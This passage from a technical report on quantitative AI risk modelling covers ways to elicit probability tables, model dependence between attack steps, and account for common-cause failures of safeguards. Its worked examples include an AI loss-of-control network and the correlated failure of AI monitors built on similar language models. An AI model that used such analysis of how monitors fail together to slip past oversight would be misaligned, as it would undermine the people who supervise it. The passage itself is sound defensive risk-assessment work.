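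P(row) = P(worst) + (P(best) − P(worst)) × share₁ × share₂ × …

Suppose a medium-sized staff leaves 0.85 of the gap, and low readiness and high capability leave 0.80 each. The product is 0.54, so the row becomes 39/15/46. It still has two peaks because the method interpolates probabilities. Good detection is now the most likely outcome, although each change on its own has the same effect as under the weights that gave a position of 0.45. When the shares are multiplied, a weakness does less damage if others are already present. If weaknesses make each other worse, the calculator will underestimate the risk.

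*Relieving the Elicitation Burden of Bayesian Belief Networks* (Wisse, 2008) describes EBBN, a method in which experts supply an anchor row for each level of the child. A patent application from the Dutch research organisation TNO, *Automated entry of conditional probability data for a decision support apparatus* (2009), sets out the steps. Experts first rank each parent's levels by their influence on the child. For each level of the child, they then name the combination of parent levels that makes it most likely and fill in that row. Finally, for each parent, they give the probabilities of the child's highest and lowest levels when that parent is at its most favourable level and all the others are at their least favourable. Software uses these answers to calculate each parent's influence.

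Three rows and two further probabilities per parent come to 14 numbers for detection and response. Suppose experts think medium quality is most likely when all four parents are at their middle level, and give 15/70/15 for that row. The middle row lies at position 0.5, so a company at 0.45 is nine tenths of the way to it from the worst row. Mixing the two rows in that proportion gives 21.5/64.5/14. Adding the middle row therefore removes the two peaks without any curve.

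TNO also specifies the order of the questions. The software asks about the child's highest level, then its lowest, then the second highest, and so on towards the middle. If it went through the levels in sequence, experts might start from their previous answer and adjust it too little.

#### Anchoring every corner

In functional interpolation, experts fill in a row for every combination in which each parent is at its best or its worst. Software fits a normal curve to each row and draws straight lines between the means and between the standard deviations. Podofillini, Mkrtchyan and Dang (2015), in *Bayesian Belief Networks and Human Error Quantification*, illustrate this with a table for operator error, on a scale from 1 (very low probability) to 5 (very high). The means of the four anchor rows are:

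| Task | Best interface | Worst interface |
|---|---|---|
| Very simple | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Very complex | 3.5 | 4.7 |

A bad interface adds 3.6 levels on a simple task but only 1.2 on a complex one. Four anchor rows directly capture this difference, which a single weight for the interface could not. The uncertainty can also vary, so that with the best interface the standard deviation is 0.42 for a simple task, 0.77 for a complex one, and therefore about 0.60 for a task of ordinary complexity.

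In the detection example, only staff size is at a middle level, so the row lies halfway between two anchor rows that experts have filled in. Suppose they gave 60/30/10 for a small staff and 20/50/30 for a large one, with the other parents as they are at this company. Interpolating the curves gives 41/42/17, while averaging the rows gives 40/40/20, so fitting a curve matters little when the anchors are close together.

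Four parents have 16 such combinations, which take 32 numbers, and each additional parent doubles both. If all the parents are yes/no variables, the anchor rows are the whole table and the method saves nothing. Podofillini and colleagues also warn that nothing checks the rows between the anchors. For example, if the chance of detection drops sharply only for the most capable agents, a straight line between the anchors will understate it for agents of medium capability.

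Parent divorcing would limit the growth. If the four parents are grouped into two pairs, each of the three small tables needs 4 anchor rows, for a total of 24 numbers. Experts can still describe the interaction within each pair. *Quantification of Bayesian Belief Net Relationships for HRA from Operational Event Analyses* (Podofillini, Mkrtchyan and Dang, 2014) added two intermediate variables to an eight-factor model of operator errors, which reduced the number of rows from 1,296 to 94.

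Røed and colleagues proposed a method in 2009 that needs no anchor rows. Experts give weights for the parents and one number, R, that controls how quickly the probability of a level falls with its weighted distance, d, from the levels of the parents:

P(level) = e^(−R × d) / (sum of the same expression over all levels)

When all four parents are at their least favourable level, the distances are 0, 1 and 2. With R = 1.7, this gives probabilities of 82%, 15% and 3%, close to the row the experts gave for this case. The same R applies to every row, so experts can't express being sure about the extremes but unsure about a mixed company.

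The last column of the table shows how the number of judgements would grow if detection and response had a fifth parent with three levels.

| Method | What experts supply | Numbers with four parents | With five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | every row | 162 | 486 |
| Functional interpolation | a row for each combination of best and worst levels | 32 | 64 |
| Cain calculator | best row, worst row, a row for each single change | 20 | 24 |
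| EBBN | a row for each level of the child, two probabilities per parent | 14 | 16 |
| InterBeta | best row, worst row, parent weights | 8 | 9 |
| Røed and colleagues | parent weights, R | 5 | 6 |

### Five methods for human reliability analysis

Mkrtchyan, Podofillini and Dang (2016), in *Methods for building Conditional Probability Tables of Bayesian Belief Networks*, compared functional interpolation, EBBN, the Cain calculator, the method of Røed and colleagues, and ranked nodes. The comparison used two simple examples designed to show which relationships each method can represent. In the version that Podofillini and colleagues presented in 2015, the probability of operator error depended on the interface (four levels), task complexity (three) and time pressure (three), so the table had 36 rows.

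One test was a dominant factor, where a very bad interface makes error likely whatever the other conditions. The other was an interaction, where high complexity and high time pressure together make error likely however good the interface is. Weights cannot represent the interaction. With three equally weighted parents, a row with two at their worst and the third at its best is only two thirds of the way from the best row to the worst. Raising the weights of complexity and time pressure would move it closer to the worst row, but each factor would then also raise the probability of error more on its own. Functional interpolation needs 8 anchor rows here. Two of them combine high complexity with high time pressure, and if experts give both a high probability of error, every row between them also gets a high probability.

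Mkrtchyan and colleagues found that the methods were limited in handling interactions among several factors and different degrees of uncertainty. Functional interpolation was the least limited, but the elicitation it requires grows exponentially. Blomaard, Nane and Hanea (2025), in *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization*, interpret the results as showing that EBBN, the Cain calculator and the method of Røed and colleagues all handled multifactor influences poorly. Podofillini and colleagues describe ranked nodes as "stiff" when factors interact strongly, based on a model they had built from 26 real events at nuclear plants and elsewhere.

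The comparison shows what the methods can express, but without observed error rates it cannot show how accurate they are. It is relevant to AI risk wherever two conditions are dangerous mainly in combination, such as an unintended goal and a breach of containment.

### InterBeta against two tables from expert groups

Barons and colleagues, one of whom helped develop InterBeta, tested it on tables that experts had already filled in completely. Five experts had estimated how many of 100 households in the Australian state of Victoria would have high, marginal, low or very low food security, depending on income, food availability and physical access to food. Their table had 12 rows and 48 entries. Ten other experts had filled in an 8-row table with the probability that honey bees would be abundant, depending on weather, environment and disease control. Each group took two days, and the bee experts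 finished in time only because the modellers had limited each parent variable to two levels.

The test gave InterBeta the best and worst rows and compared its other rows with the experts'. With equal weights it failed badly on two kinds of household:

| Household | High food security, experts' average | InterBeta, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, good availability and access | 22% | 46% |
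| High income, poor availability, good access | 87% | 46% |

Income matters far more than the other two factors, so weighting all three equally understates its influence. In rows away from the extremes, when experts put most of the probability on one level, InterBeta also tended to give that level too little and the neighbouring levels too much.

Giving the parents different weights corrected most of this error. Barons and colleagues measured what remained with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical rows and grows as they differ. The row with the 46% in the second line of the table has a divergence of about 0.37. The average over the whole probability table was 0.05 with parent weights, 0.03 with separate weights for each level, and 0.02 with a separate weight for each row. One expert's table was harder to reproduce. Its divergence was 0.13 with parent weights and 0.10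 with a weight for every row, and fell to 0.03 only when every row had its own curve. Some of this expert's rows evidently did not lie between the best and the worst.

On the bee table, the Cain calculator came slightly closer to the experts' average than InterBeta with parent weights (0.002 versus 0.006). But the calculator required experts to supply five of the eight rows, so it filled in only three.

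These results are the best InterBeta could achieve, because software fitted the weights to the complete tables. Experts who give weights without seeing a table will do worse, and the test doesn't show by how much.

### InterBeta, ranked nodes and functional interpolation on 34 tables

Blomaard and colleagues repeated this kind of test on 34 tables. Eleven came from the bee study and seven from the food study, counting individual experts and group averages separately. The other 16 came from a network on polar bear survival, which eight experts had filled in by consensus. For each method, software again searched for the inputs that produced the closest match to the full table. Blomaard and colleagues measured the divergence and also counted how often the calculated row and the original had the same most likely level.

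The paper's main example is its largest table, which covers sea ice and has 72 rows and 288 entries. The counts include every entry in an elicited row.

| Method | Numbers elicited | Average divergence | Same most likely level |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterBeta, best and worst rows | 8 | 0.23 | 71% |
| InterBeta, parent weights | 11 | 0.13 | 76% |
| InterBeta, a weight for every row | 78 | 0.03 | 82% |
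| Functional interpolation, beta curves | 32 | 0.25 | 63% |
| Ranked nodes | 16 | 0.35 | 57% |

Blomaard and colleagues conclude that InterBeta with parent weights performed best, combining good accuracy with a low burden. The sea ice table supports this but is not typical. Functional interpolation elicits all eight rows of each bee table, so it reproduces the experts' answers exactly. In 20 of the other 23 tables, functional interpolation with beta curves had a lower divergence than InterBeta with parent weights. The average divergence across the 23 was 0.11 for functional interpolation, 0.16 for InterBeta with parent weights and 0.21 for ranked nodes. InterBeta's advantage is that it needs far fewer judgements. For the food table, it needed 11 numbers, while functional interpolation needed 32 of the table's 48.

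Parent weights helped most where one parent dominated. In one polar bear table, they reduced the divergence from 0.70 to 0.20. With only the best and worst rows, InterBeta's average divergence over the 23 tables was 0.36, worse than either of the other methods, so the weights are worth the extra effort to elicit.

#### Does a middle row help?

Blomaard and colleagues also gave InterBeta a third anchor row, with every parent at a middle level. In one polar bear table on prey, the divergence had stayed at 0.26 even with a weight for every row, but a middle row and parent weights reduced it to 0.06. The curves for mixed conditions in that table apparently did not lie on a line between the extremes, and the extra row let the line bend.

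But with parent weights, the middle row increased the divergence in 14 of the 16 polar bear tables, including from 0.13 to 0.65 for sea ice. The most likely level was still right more often in five of the 16 tables and less often in one. The extra row may have made the curves too narrow, since the divergence rises sharply when a row gives almost no probability to something the experts thought possible. Curves that are too narrow would be a serious fault in a model of rare accidents, so a modeller who adds a middle row should check the small probabilities as well as the most likely levels.

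#### Combining the weights

The study also tried different ways of combining the parents' weights into a position. A plain geometric mean multiplies them, so any parent at its worst level, which counts as 0, makes the row identical to the worst row. For detection and response, this would happen in 65 of the 81 rows, including the row for the example company. A plain geometric mean suits requirements that are all essential, but not factors that can make up for each other. On simulated tables with three parents, the ordinary mean generally did as well as or better than a modified geometric mean that avoids the zeros.

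#### Letting experts choose the rows

The worst row in an AI risk model may describe a company that no expert has ever seen. Blomaard and colleagues propose a variant called ExtraBeta, in which experts choose one fairly good and one fairly bad combination of parent levels that they know, and software extends the line beyond them. When the researchers tried different pairs of rows on the existing tables, many pairs did as well as the best and worst rows, and some did better. Accuracy was higher when the two rows differed more. If one parent dominates, it should be at its best level in the good row and at its worst in the bad one.

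No experts have yet used ExtraBeta in a real elicitation. Extending the line to extreme cases also assumes that they differ from milder ones only in degree, but a catastrophe may involve something that never happens in milder conditions.

### Using a calculated table as a first draft

A modeller can also start from a calculated table and let experts correct it. *Alternative Initial Probability Tables for Elicitation of Bayesian Belief Networks* (Phillipson, Langenkamp and Wolthuis, 2021) describes three ways to generate such a draft from weights for the parents, without any anchor rows. The first, from a 2019 paper by Hassall and colleagues, spreads the probability widely over all the levels. The second, Weighted Diagonal, gives a probability above zero to at most two levels in each row. The third, Weighted Diamond, puts all the probability on one level at each of the two extremes and spreads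 it equally over all levels in the middle.

For the example company, at position 0.45, the drafts are very different:

| Draft | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassall and colleagues | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Weighted Diagonal | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Weighted Diamond | 37% | 37% | 27% |

The drafts also differ at the extremes. When every parent is in its best state, the draft from Hassall's algorithm gives good detection a probability of only 56%, while the other two give it 100%. Phillipson and colleagues intend these patterns as starting points for work with experts, so the differences would not matter if experts corrected the drafts thoroughly.

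Barons and colleagues report that Hassall's team found users tended to accept the prefilled values and made relatively few changes. Some users were daunted by the number of tables they still had to complete, and others had no strong opinion about the relationship. Experts on AI risk are likely to be in both positions. If they anchor on the prefilled values, the final table will mostly reflect the modeller's choice of algorithm while appearing to have expert approval.

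A modeller can test for this by asking experts for a few rows before showing them the draft, preferably including one where several conditions are bad at once. If the experts' rows differ greatly from the draft, the algorithm is wrong for that variable and light editing won't fix the draft. The experts' rows can then serve as anchors for a better table. Zeros produced by Weighted Diagonal need particular attention, because if an expert overlooks one, the table will treat a possible outcome as impossible.

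## Dependence between steps and shared causes

The techniques described so far shorten the probability table of one variable. A modeller can reduce the number of probabilities further by assuming that variables neither affect each other nor share causes. An attack with six necessary steps then requires only six probabilities, which the modeller multiplies together. This assumption takes the least work of any simplification, but it can also cause the largest error in the final estimate.

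### Why multiplying averages goes wrong

Suppose an attacker relies on an AI system for six necessary steps, and experts don't know how capable the system is. Each step succeeds with probability 0.9 if the system is strong and 0.1 if it is weak. The two cases are equally likely, and within each case the steps are independent.

An expert asked about any single step will correctly answer 0.5, and multiplying six of these answers gives 0.5⁶, or 0.016. But a strong system completes all six steps with probability 0.9⁶ = 0.53, and a weak one almost never does. Since the system is equally likely to be strong or weak, the true probability is 0.27, about 17 times the product. The product is too low because multiplying the answers is only valid if the steps are independent. Here, success at one step is evidence of a strong system, which will probably succeed at the others too.

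For alternative routes, assuming independence overestimates the probability of success instead of underestimating it. If any one of six routes is enough, the independence formula gives 1 − 0.5⁶ = 0.98. But a weak system fails on all six routes with probability 0.53, so the true probability of success is 0.73.

| Steps or routes | All necessary, assuming independence | All necessary, true value | One is enough, assuming independence | One is enough, true value |
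|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.016 | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.17 | 0.999 | 0.83 |

When every step is necessary, the error grows as the modeller divides the scenario into more steps. Critics have raised the same problem with multi-step estimates of AI catastrophe. The error is smaller when the shared cause has less effect on each step. With step probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, the true figure for six steps is 0.025, less than twice the product. It is therefore worth asking experts whether learning any single fact would greatly change their answers about most of the steps.

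Dependence can also be negative. In the earlier example, the careful intruder was bad at getting in but good at avoiding detection, and the noisy one was the opposite, so multiplying the average probabilities gave an estimate that was too high.

A modeller can check how much dependence could matter without asking experts anything new. An attack can't be more probable than its least probable step, which here is 0.5. If the steps tend to succeed together, the true value lies between the product of the step probabilities, 0.016, and that limit. A company that would make the same decision at both ends of this range doesn't need to estimate the dependence more precisely.

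### Asking about each step given the earlier ones

It is possible to allow for dependence and still ask only six questions. By the definition of conditional probability, two steps both succeed with probability P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁). Applying the definition again for each further step gives the chain rule:

P(all steps succeed) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × … × P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The rule is exact for any kind of dependence between steps. A full network in which each of six steps depended on all the earlier ones would need 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 probabilities, because each step needs one for every combination of earlier successes and failures. But the attack ends when any step fails, so only the combination in which every earlier step succeeded affects the result. The calculation therefore needs just six probabilities, one per step.

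In the example, the correct answers are 0.5, 0.82, 0.89, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.90, and their product is 0.27. The first success raises the probability that the system is strong from 0.5 to 0.9, and the second raises it to 0.99. The number of questions is the same as when experts are asked about isolated steps, but the questions are harder because experts have to make this adjustment in their heads.

The wording of the question also affects the result. If the question mentions only the step immediately before, the correct answer is 0.82 for each of the last five steps, and the product falls to 0.19. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses this shorter question together with a benchmark score. The shorter question is enough if the previous step could not have succeeded without all the steps before it. Otherwise, the question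 should list all the earlier steps.

The same method works for alternative routes. The expert estimates the probability that each route fails given that all the earlier ones have failed, and the modeller multiplies these and subtracts the product from 1.

#### What the shorter model can no longer answer

A chain of this kind contains no information about what happens after a step fails, so the modeller can't use it to find the probability of the fifth step on its own, or to work out what a failure at the second step implies about the fifth. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their network cannot give the probability of one step given another, although it does give the overall probability of a successful attack.

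The chain can also mislead a company about the effect of a change. Suppose the target's passwords leak, so the first step now succeeds whether the AI system is strong or weak. Replacing the first number with 1 and leaving the others alone raises the estimate from 0.27 to 0.53, but the true probability rises only to 0.30. Before the leak, most weak systems failed at the first step, so the later numbers apply to attacks mostly by strong systems. After the leak, weak systems also pass the first step, then fail at a later one.

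Changing one step can change the mix of strong and weak systems that reach the next, so a modeller has to re-estimate the later steps as well. This is unnecessary if the change multiplies the success rates of strong and weak systems by the same factor, because the mix then stays the same.

### Adding the shared cause to the network

The modeller can solve both problems by adding a common parent, a variable for the AI system's strength with an arrow to each step. This takes 13 numbers, one for the parent and two for each step. The probability that the whole attack succeeds is then 0.27, or 0.30 after the password leak. The model also works after a failure. If the first step fails, the probability of success at any other step falls from 0.5 to 0.18.

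The questions are easier than those in the chain because experts do not have to infer a system's strength from its earlier successes. They estimate how a strong system would do at a step, and then how a weak one would.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* recommends using a common parent when modellers can identify the shared cause, such as an attacker's skill. General AI capability is another shared cause. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that is useful for creating malware is probably also useful for evading detection. A benchmark score can serve as the common parent for such steps.

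A score doesn't capture every cause the steps share, however. Two attackers with the same AI system may differ in skill, and their targets may differ in how well they are defended. If the modeller adds a second yes/no parent for the target's defences, each step needs four numbers, and the model grows from 13 numbers to 26. Leaving out this parent keeps part of the error from assuming independence, even though the network appears to account for shared causes.

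### Safeguards that fail together

Engineers face the same problem with backup equipment. Two pumps may stop together because they have the same design fault or because the same technician serviced both incorrectly. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. The beta-factor model represents it with one extra number, β, the share of a component's failures that come from a cause disabling the whole group. If each component fails with probability Q, then

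P(common failure) = β × Q
P(separate failure of one component) = (1 − β) × Q

Suppose a company has two safeguards that each fail 1% of the time, and β, the share of each safeguard's failures that come from a common cause, is 0.1. A common cause then disables both 0.1% of the time. Each also fails separately 0.9% of the time, so both fail separately 0.0081% of the time. The total probability that both fail is about 0.11%, whereas assuming independence gives 0.01%.

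Adding more copies of the safeguard then does little good. A third copy lowers the probability that all fail only from 0.108% to 0.100%, because the common cause disables it too. A third safeguard that shares no causes of failure with the others lowers the probability to 0.022%, even if it fails 20% of the time. AI monitors may share causes of failure in this way. If a company builds several on similar language models, a harmful action that one fails to flag may get past the rest. A weaker monitor built in a different way could then add more protection than another good one of the same type.

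#### When only some of the safeguards fail

The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause disables either every component in the group or none. *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission handbook for its analysts, notes that nuclear plants have largely replaced this model with ones that allow for failures of only some components. The commission's models use alpha factors, which are the shares of failure events that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. Analysts can calculate these directly from records.

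For example, suppose that out of 100 failure events in a group of three components, 95 involved one component, 3 involved two and 2 involved all three. The alpha factors are then 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. If each component fails 1% of the time, all three fail with probability

(0.95 × 0.01)³ + 1.5 × (0.95 × 0.01) × (0.03 × 0.01) + 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0205%

The middle term covers the case where two components fail together and the third fails separately. In the same records, 5% of the failure events involved more than one component. Under the regulator's formula, which assumes the components are tested at staggered times, shared causes then make up 5% of each component's failure probability, so β is 0.05. The beta-factor model gives 0.050%, more than twice as high, because it treats a cause that disables two components as if it disabled all three.

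The NRC still considers the beta factor useful when data on common causes are limited or a simpler approach will do. The first condition applies to AI safeguards, since nobody has a comparable set of records for them. An expert would have to estimate β by answering a question such as "Of the cases this monitor misses, what share would the other monitor miss for the same reason?" This estimate largely determines the joint failure probability, which in the example with two safeguards is 0.02% when β is 0.01 and 0.50% when β is 0.5.

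### The five THERP levels

Nuclear engineers have a similar method for people. An operator who has misread one instrument may go on to misread the next, so an analyst who multiplies the two error probabilities will underestimate the danger. The THERP handbook asks the analyst to choose one of five levels of dependence. If k is the probability that the second action fails on its own, the level determines the probability that it fails after the first has failed:

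| Dependence | Probability that the second action fails | With k = 0.01 | With k = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five formulas are versions of one weighted average:

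P(second fails | first failed) = a + (1 − a) × k

The weight a is 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%. The example with two safeguards and a β of 0.1 falls between low and moderate dependence, because the second safeguard fails in about 11% of the cases where the first fails.

For a very reliable action, with k at 0.0001, moving from zero to low dependence makes the second failure 500 times more probable. The handbook gave no documented basis for the weights and recommended revising them when data became available, but according to Yang and Park, analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

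The two researchers made a first attempt to estimate the weights from errors by student operators starting up a simulated reactor. Eight pairs of actions gave values of a from 20% to 100%, which suggests that a single level can't describe them all. But each value depends on only one or two trials in which both actions failed. The calculation also needs a value for k without dependence, which the experiment couldn't provide, so the researchers used the SPAR-H base rate of 0.001.

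The choice of base rate, k, strongly affects the results. In one pair of actions, the first failed in 5 of 15 trials, and the second also failed in one of those five. Setting k to 0.001 gives a weight of 20%. If students would have failed the second action 20% of the time anyway, the same data would indicate no dependence. Students made many errors on this simulator, so a base rate meant for trained operators probably overstates the dependence.

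The study also found that dependence was weaker when the two actions used different areas of the screen and stronger when they involved different kinds of mental activity. The second effect may occur because diagnosing a problem and then acting on it form a single task. Yang and Park describe these results as preliminary.

An AI company could use the THERP dependence levels for staff who review an agent's actions. If the same person sees two alerts a few minutes apart and dismisses the first as a false alarm, the second review is not an independent check. A modeller would have to guess the level, but could easily calculate the risk at two neighbouring levels and see whether the difference matters.

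#### Choosing a level with a Bayesian or a fuzzy system

Analysts often choose the level of dependence between two tasks by judgement, which is hard for others to trace or repeat. *Comparing the Treatment of Uncertainty in Bayesian Networks and Fuzzy Expert Systems*, by Baraldi, Podofillini and colleagues, compares two ways of calculating the level from how close together in time the tasks are, how similar their cues and goals are, and how similar the people performing them are. A Bayesian network gives each level a probability, while a fuzzy system gives each level a degree of membership from 0 to 1, which expresses how well the level's description fits. Several levels can fit fully at once in a fuzzy system.

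Both systems started from the same 24 rules from experts and filled in the missing combinations automatically, with the Bayesian network using ranked nodes. In the first case study, the network's results were about one level of dependence higher than the fuzzy system's, only because the two systems filled in the missing combinations differently. The researchers then gave the network the fuzzy system's completed rules, so that any remaining difference would come from how each system handled uncertainty.

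The fuzzy system and the network gave similar results with precise inputs, and fairly similar results when the analyst was unsure only about the time between the tasks. In a third case, where the analyst could give only a range for three of the four inputs, the fuzzy system rated low, medium and high dependence as equally good fits, while the network put most of the probability on low and medium. A cautious analyst might choose high dependence from the fuzzy result and medium from the network. If the second action has a base error probability of 0.001, these choices give conditional error probabilities of 0.50 and 0.14.

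Baraldi and colleagues recommend the Bayesian network when analysts can express their uncertainty as probabilities, because its output fits directly into a probabilistic risk assessment. They find the fuzzy system more transparent when knowledge is very limited. A network needs a distribution over a range, usually a uniform one, which implies that the upper and lower halves are equally likely even if the analyst has no reason to think so. No data were available to show which system was more accurate. For a causal model of AI risk, the network has a practical advantage because a modeller can multiply its probabilities with others, but cannot do this with degrees of membership.

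### Correlations and copulas

Experts sometimes believe that variables move together but can't name a common cause. A copula, a mathematical function that joins separate distributions into a joint one, can represent this dependence. *A Methodology* explains that a copula leaves each event's probability unchanged and controls only how the events depend on each other. The methodology's cyber example omits copulas for simplicity.

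The most common type, the Gaussian copula, gives each step a hidden score from a bell-shaped curve. The step succeeds if its score is high enough, and the scores are correlated. For six steps that each succeed with probability 0.5, one correlation shared by all the pairs changes the result as follows:

| Correlation between hidden scores | Probability that all six steps succeed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.016 |
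| 0.2 | 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

Experts rarely think in correlations, but they can estimate how likely one variable is to be above its median if another is above its own. An answer of one half means no dependence. With a Gaussian copula, an answer of two thirds corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, or a rank correlation of about 0.48. A rank correlation compares the order of values, not their size, so it has the same meaning for money, probabilities and numbers of attackers.

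Non-parametric Bayesian networks apply this idea to a whole diagram. Each variable keeps its own distribution, and each arrow has a rank correlation instead of rows in a table. When a child has several parents, the correlations after the first are conditional on the parents already considered. Four correlations, plus two numbers for the variable's own distribution, would replace the 162 numbers in the table for detection and response. These networks are usually built with a Gaussian copula, which can't represent an interaction such as readiness mattering only if somebody is on duty.

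Correlations are most useful for quantities. *A Methodology* lists as a limitation that it doesn't model the link between the number of attackers and their probability of success, although more people would probably try an attack that was likely to work. Suppose there are either 100 or 1,000 attackers, each attacker's probability of success is either 0.01 or 0.1, and the two values of each quantity are equally likely. Multiplying the averages gives about 30 successful attacks. If the larger number of attackers always goes with the higher probability of success, the expected number is about 50.

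For rare events, the type of copula matters as well as the correlation. If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, a Gaussian copula gives a joint failure probability of 0.13%. A Student's t copula with four degrees of freedom, in which extreme values occur together more often, gives 0.29%. Experts who have never seen either safeguard fail have no basis for choosing between the two copulas.

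### How much dependence to model

Even a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that could be correlated. Jackson and colleagues see the effort of modelling these dependencies well as a strong practical reason to keep models small. They also warn that modelling dependence explicitly can introduce new parameters so uncertain that adding them defeats the purpose.

The warning applies more strongly to asking for 45 separate correlations than to using a single shared cause. In the copula example, if experts can say only that the correlation is between 0.2 and 0.8, the estimate ranges from 0.055 to 0.27, about a factor of five. But even 0.055 is more than three times the estimate under independence. Setting the correlation to zero is also a guess, and almost certainly a bad one for steps that depend on the same AI system.

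A few well-chosen arrows can capture much of the dependence. In the loss-of-control network, capability already influences the unintended goal, the quality of detection and the four causes of a containment breach. Safety effort influences the goal and detection but not the causes of a breach, although a careless company is also more likely to misconfigure its systems. Suppose safety effort is equally likely to be low or high. If it is low, the probability of misconfiguration is 0.4 and that of poor detection is 0.5. If it is high, both are 0.1. The two problems then occur together with probability 0.105, but a model without an arrow from safety effort to misconfiguration gives 0.075. Adding that arrow to the network, which has three levels of safety effort, would take six more numbers.

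## Making each expert judgement cheaper

The total effort required of experts is the number of judgements multiplied by the effort each takes, and the techniques described so far mostly reduce the number. With InterBeta, the loss-of-control network needs 65 numbers instead of 219. If each expert still gives four answers per number in each of two rounds, they give 520 answers, which takes almost nine hours at one minute per answer. To reduce the effort per answer, a modeller can ask easier questions, use the full procedure only for the few numbers that matter most, or let a language model answer.

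### The full procedure

Murray and colleagues modelled nine types of AI-enabled cyberattack and questioned experts using the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each expert first estimates every quantity alone. The experts then discuss their estimates and reasons as a group and revise their own figures, which the analyst then combines.

For each estimate, the expert gives the two ends of a plausible range, a best guess, and their confidence in the range. People tend to make a range too narrow when they have to give it at a fixed level of confidence, such as 90%. The protocol reduces this error by letting experts choose the range first and then state how confident they are in it. The analyst then has to make the ranges comparable. If an expert gives a best guess of 0.30 and is 60% confident in a range from 0.20 to 0.45, stretching each side by half gives a 90% range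 from about 0.15 to 0.53. Murray and colleagues instead fit a beta curve to each expert's answers, with the best guess at its peak.

Human experts gave estimates for only one of the nine models, the one covering ransomware attacks on small companies. It had ten uncertain quantities and five levels of AI capability, so each expert gave 50 estimates per round, with written reasons. Of the 43 experts invited, nine took part. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* puts the commitment at up to a month of part-time work for one model. Even so, some answers looked like mistakes. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline without it, and another gave the same estimate at every capability level.

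The IDEA studies of AI risk count all experts equally. Roger Cooke's classical model (1991) gives more weight to experts who do well on questions whose answers the analyst knows. For each question, the expert estimates the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Over 20 questions, the true values should fall into the four resulting intervals about 1, 9, 9 and 1 times. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would miss this pattern by at least as much. An expert who matches it exactly scores 1, while one whose ranges are too narrow, with counts of 6, 4, 4 and 6, scores about 0.000001. The analyst multiplies the calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, so an expert can't earn a high weight by giving very wide ones.

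Performance weighting requires experts to answer extra questions with known answers, on a subject similar to the one they are judging. Benchmark results could test an expert's knowledge of AI capabilities, but there are few equivalents for the behaviour of attackers. The weights may also make little difference. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) compares estimates from a study of ice sheets and sea level. The study's performance-weighted median for 2050 under high warming was close to its equally weighted one.

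### Easier questions

*How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 1999) describes a faster method. The team designed it while building a network for cancer treatment, because existing methods took so long per probability that they could not finish. The modeller writes each question as ordinary text beside a scale marked with both words and numbers, and the expert marks a point on the scale. For the loss-of-control network, a question might read, "Consider a company with a small monitoring staff and a highly capable agent. How likely is it that detection will be poor?"

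van der Gaag and colleagues warn that quick answers can be quite inaccurate, and they intend them as a first step towards more careful ones. When the team later tested the cancer network on real patients, it predicted the correct stage of the disease for 85% of them. But a network can identify the right stage without having accurate small probabilities. On a scale ten centimetres long, 0.01 and 0.001 are less than a millimetre apart, so a modeller who needs to tell them apart should use a logarithmic scale.

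Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) ask assessors for likelihood bands instead of point estimates. According to *A Methodology*, these bands span orders of magnitude, and assessors combine them with severity levels. To estimate a likelihood, assessors multiply three probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if they do. Jackson and colleagues add that assessors must document their assumptions and uncertainty.

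If each band covers a factor of ten, the middle of the band (on a logarithmic scale) is wrong by a factor of at most 3.2. The product of three such values could be wrong by a factor of 32 if all three errors go the same way. If the errors are independent, the product will be within a factor of about 7 of the true value nine times out of ten. Bands work best for rare events, because a band from 0.1 to 1 groups a step that usually fails with one that almost always succeeds.

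In pairwise comparison, an expert judges only which of two things is more likely and by how much. Suppose they judge that a misconfiguration is 1.5 times as likely to lead to a breach as a software flaw, a flaw twice as likely as excessive permissions, and excessive permissions twice as likely as an insider's help. One direct estimate of 0.30 for the misconfiguration then gives 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 for the others. Additional comparisons can reveal mistakes. These answers imply that a misconfiguration is six times as likely to lead to a breach as an insider's help, so an expert who puts the ratio at three has contradicted themselves. The comparisons don't establish the absolute probabilities. If the direct estimate should have been 0.15, all four probabilities are double what they should be, so it is worth using the full procedure for that estimate.

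An ordering requires even less of the expert, who may say only that the probability of a misconfiguration rises with the agent's capability. If the modeller treats every set of three probabilities in that order as equally likely, their averages are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, whether misconfigurations are rare or common. Adding an estimate of 0.4 for high capability changes the other two averages to 0.13 and 0.27, fairly close to the 0.1 and 0.2 in the earlier example. Orderings are therefore most useful for filling gaps between numerical estimates and catching answers that contradict the expected order.

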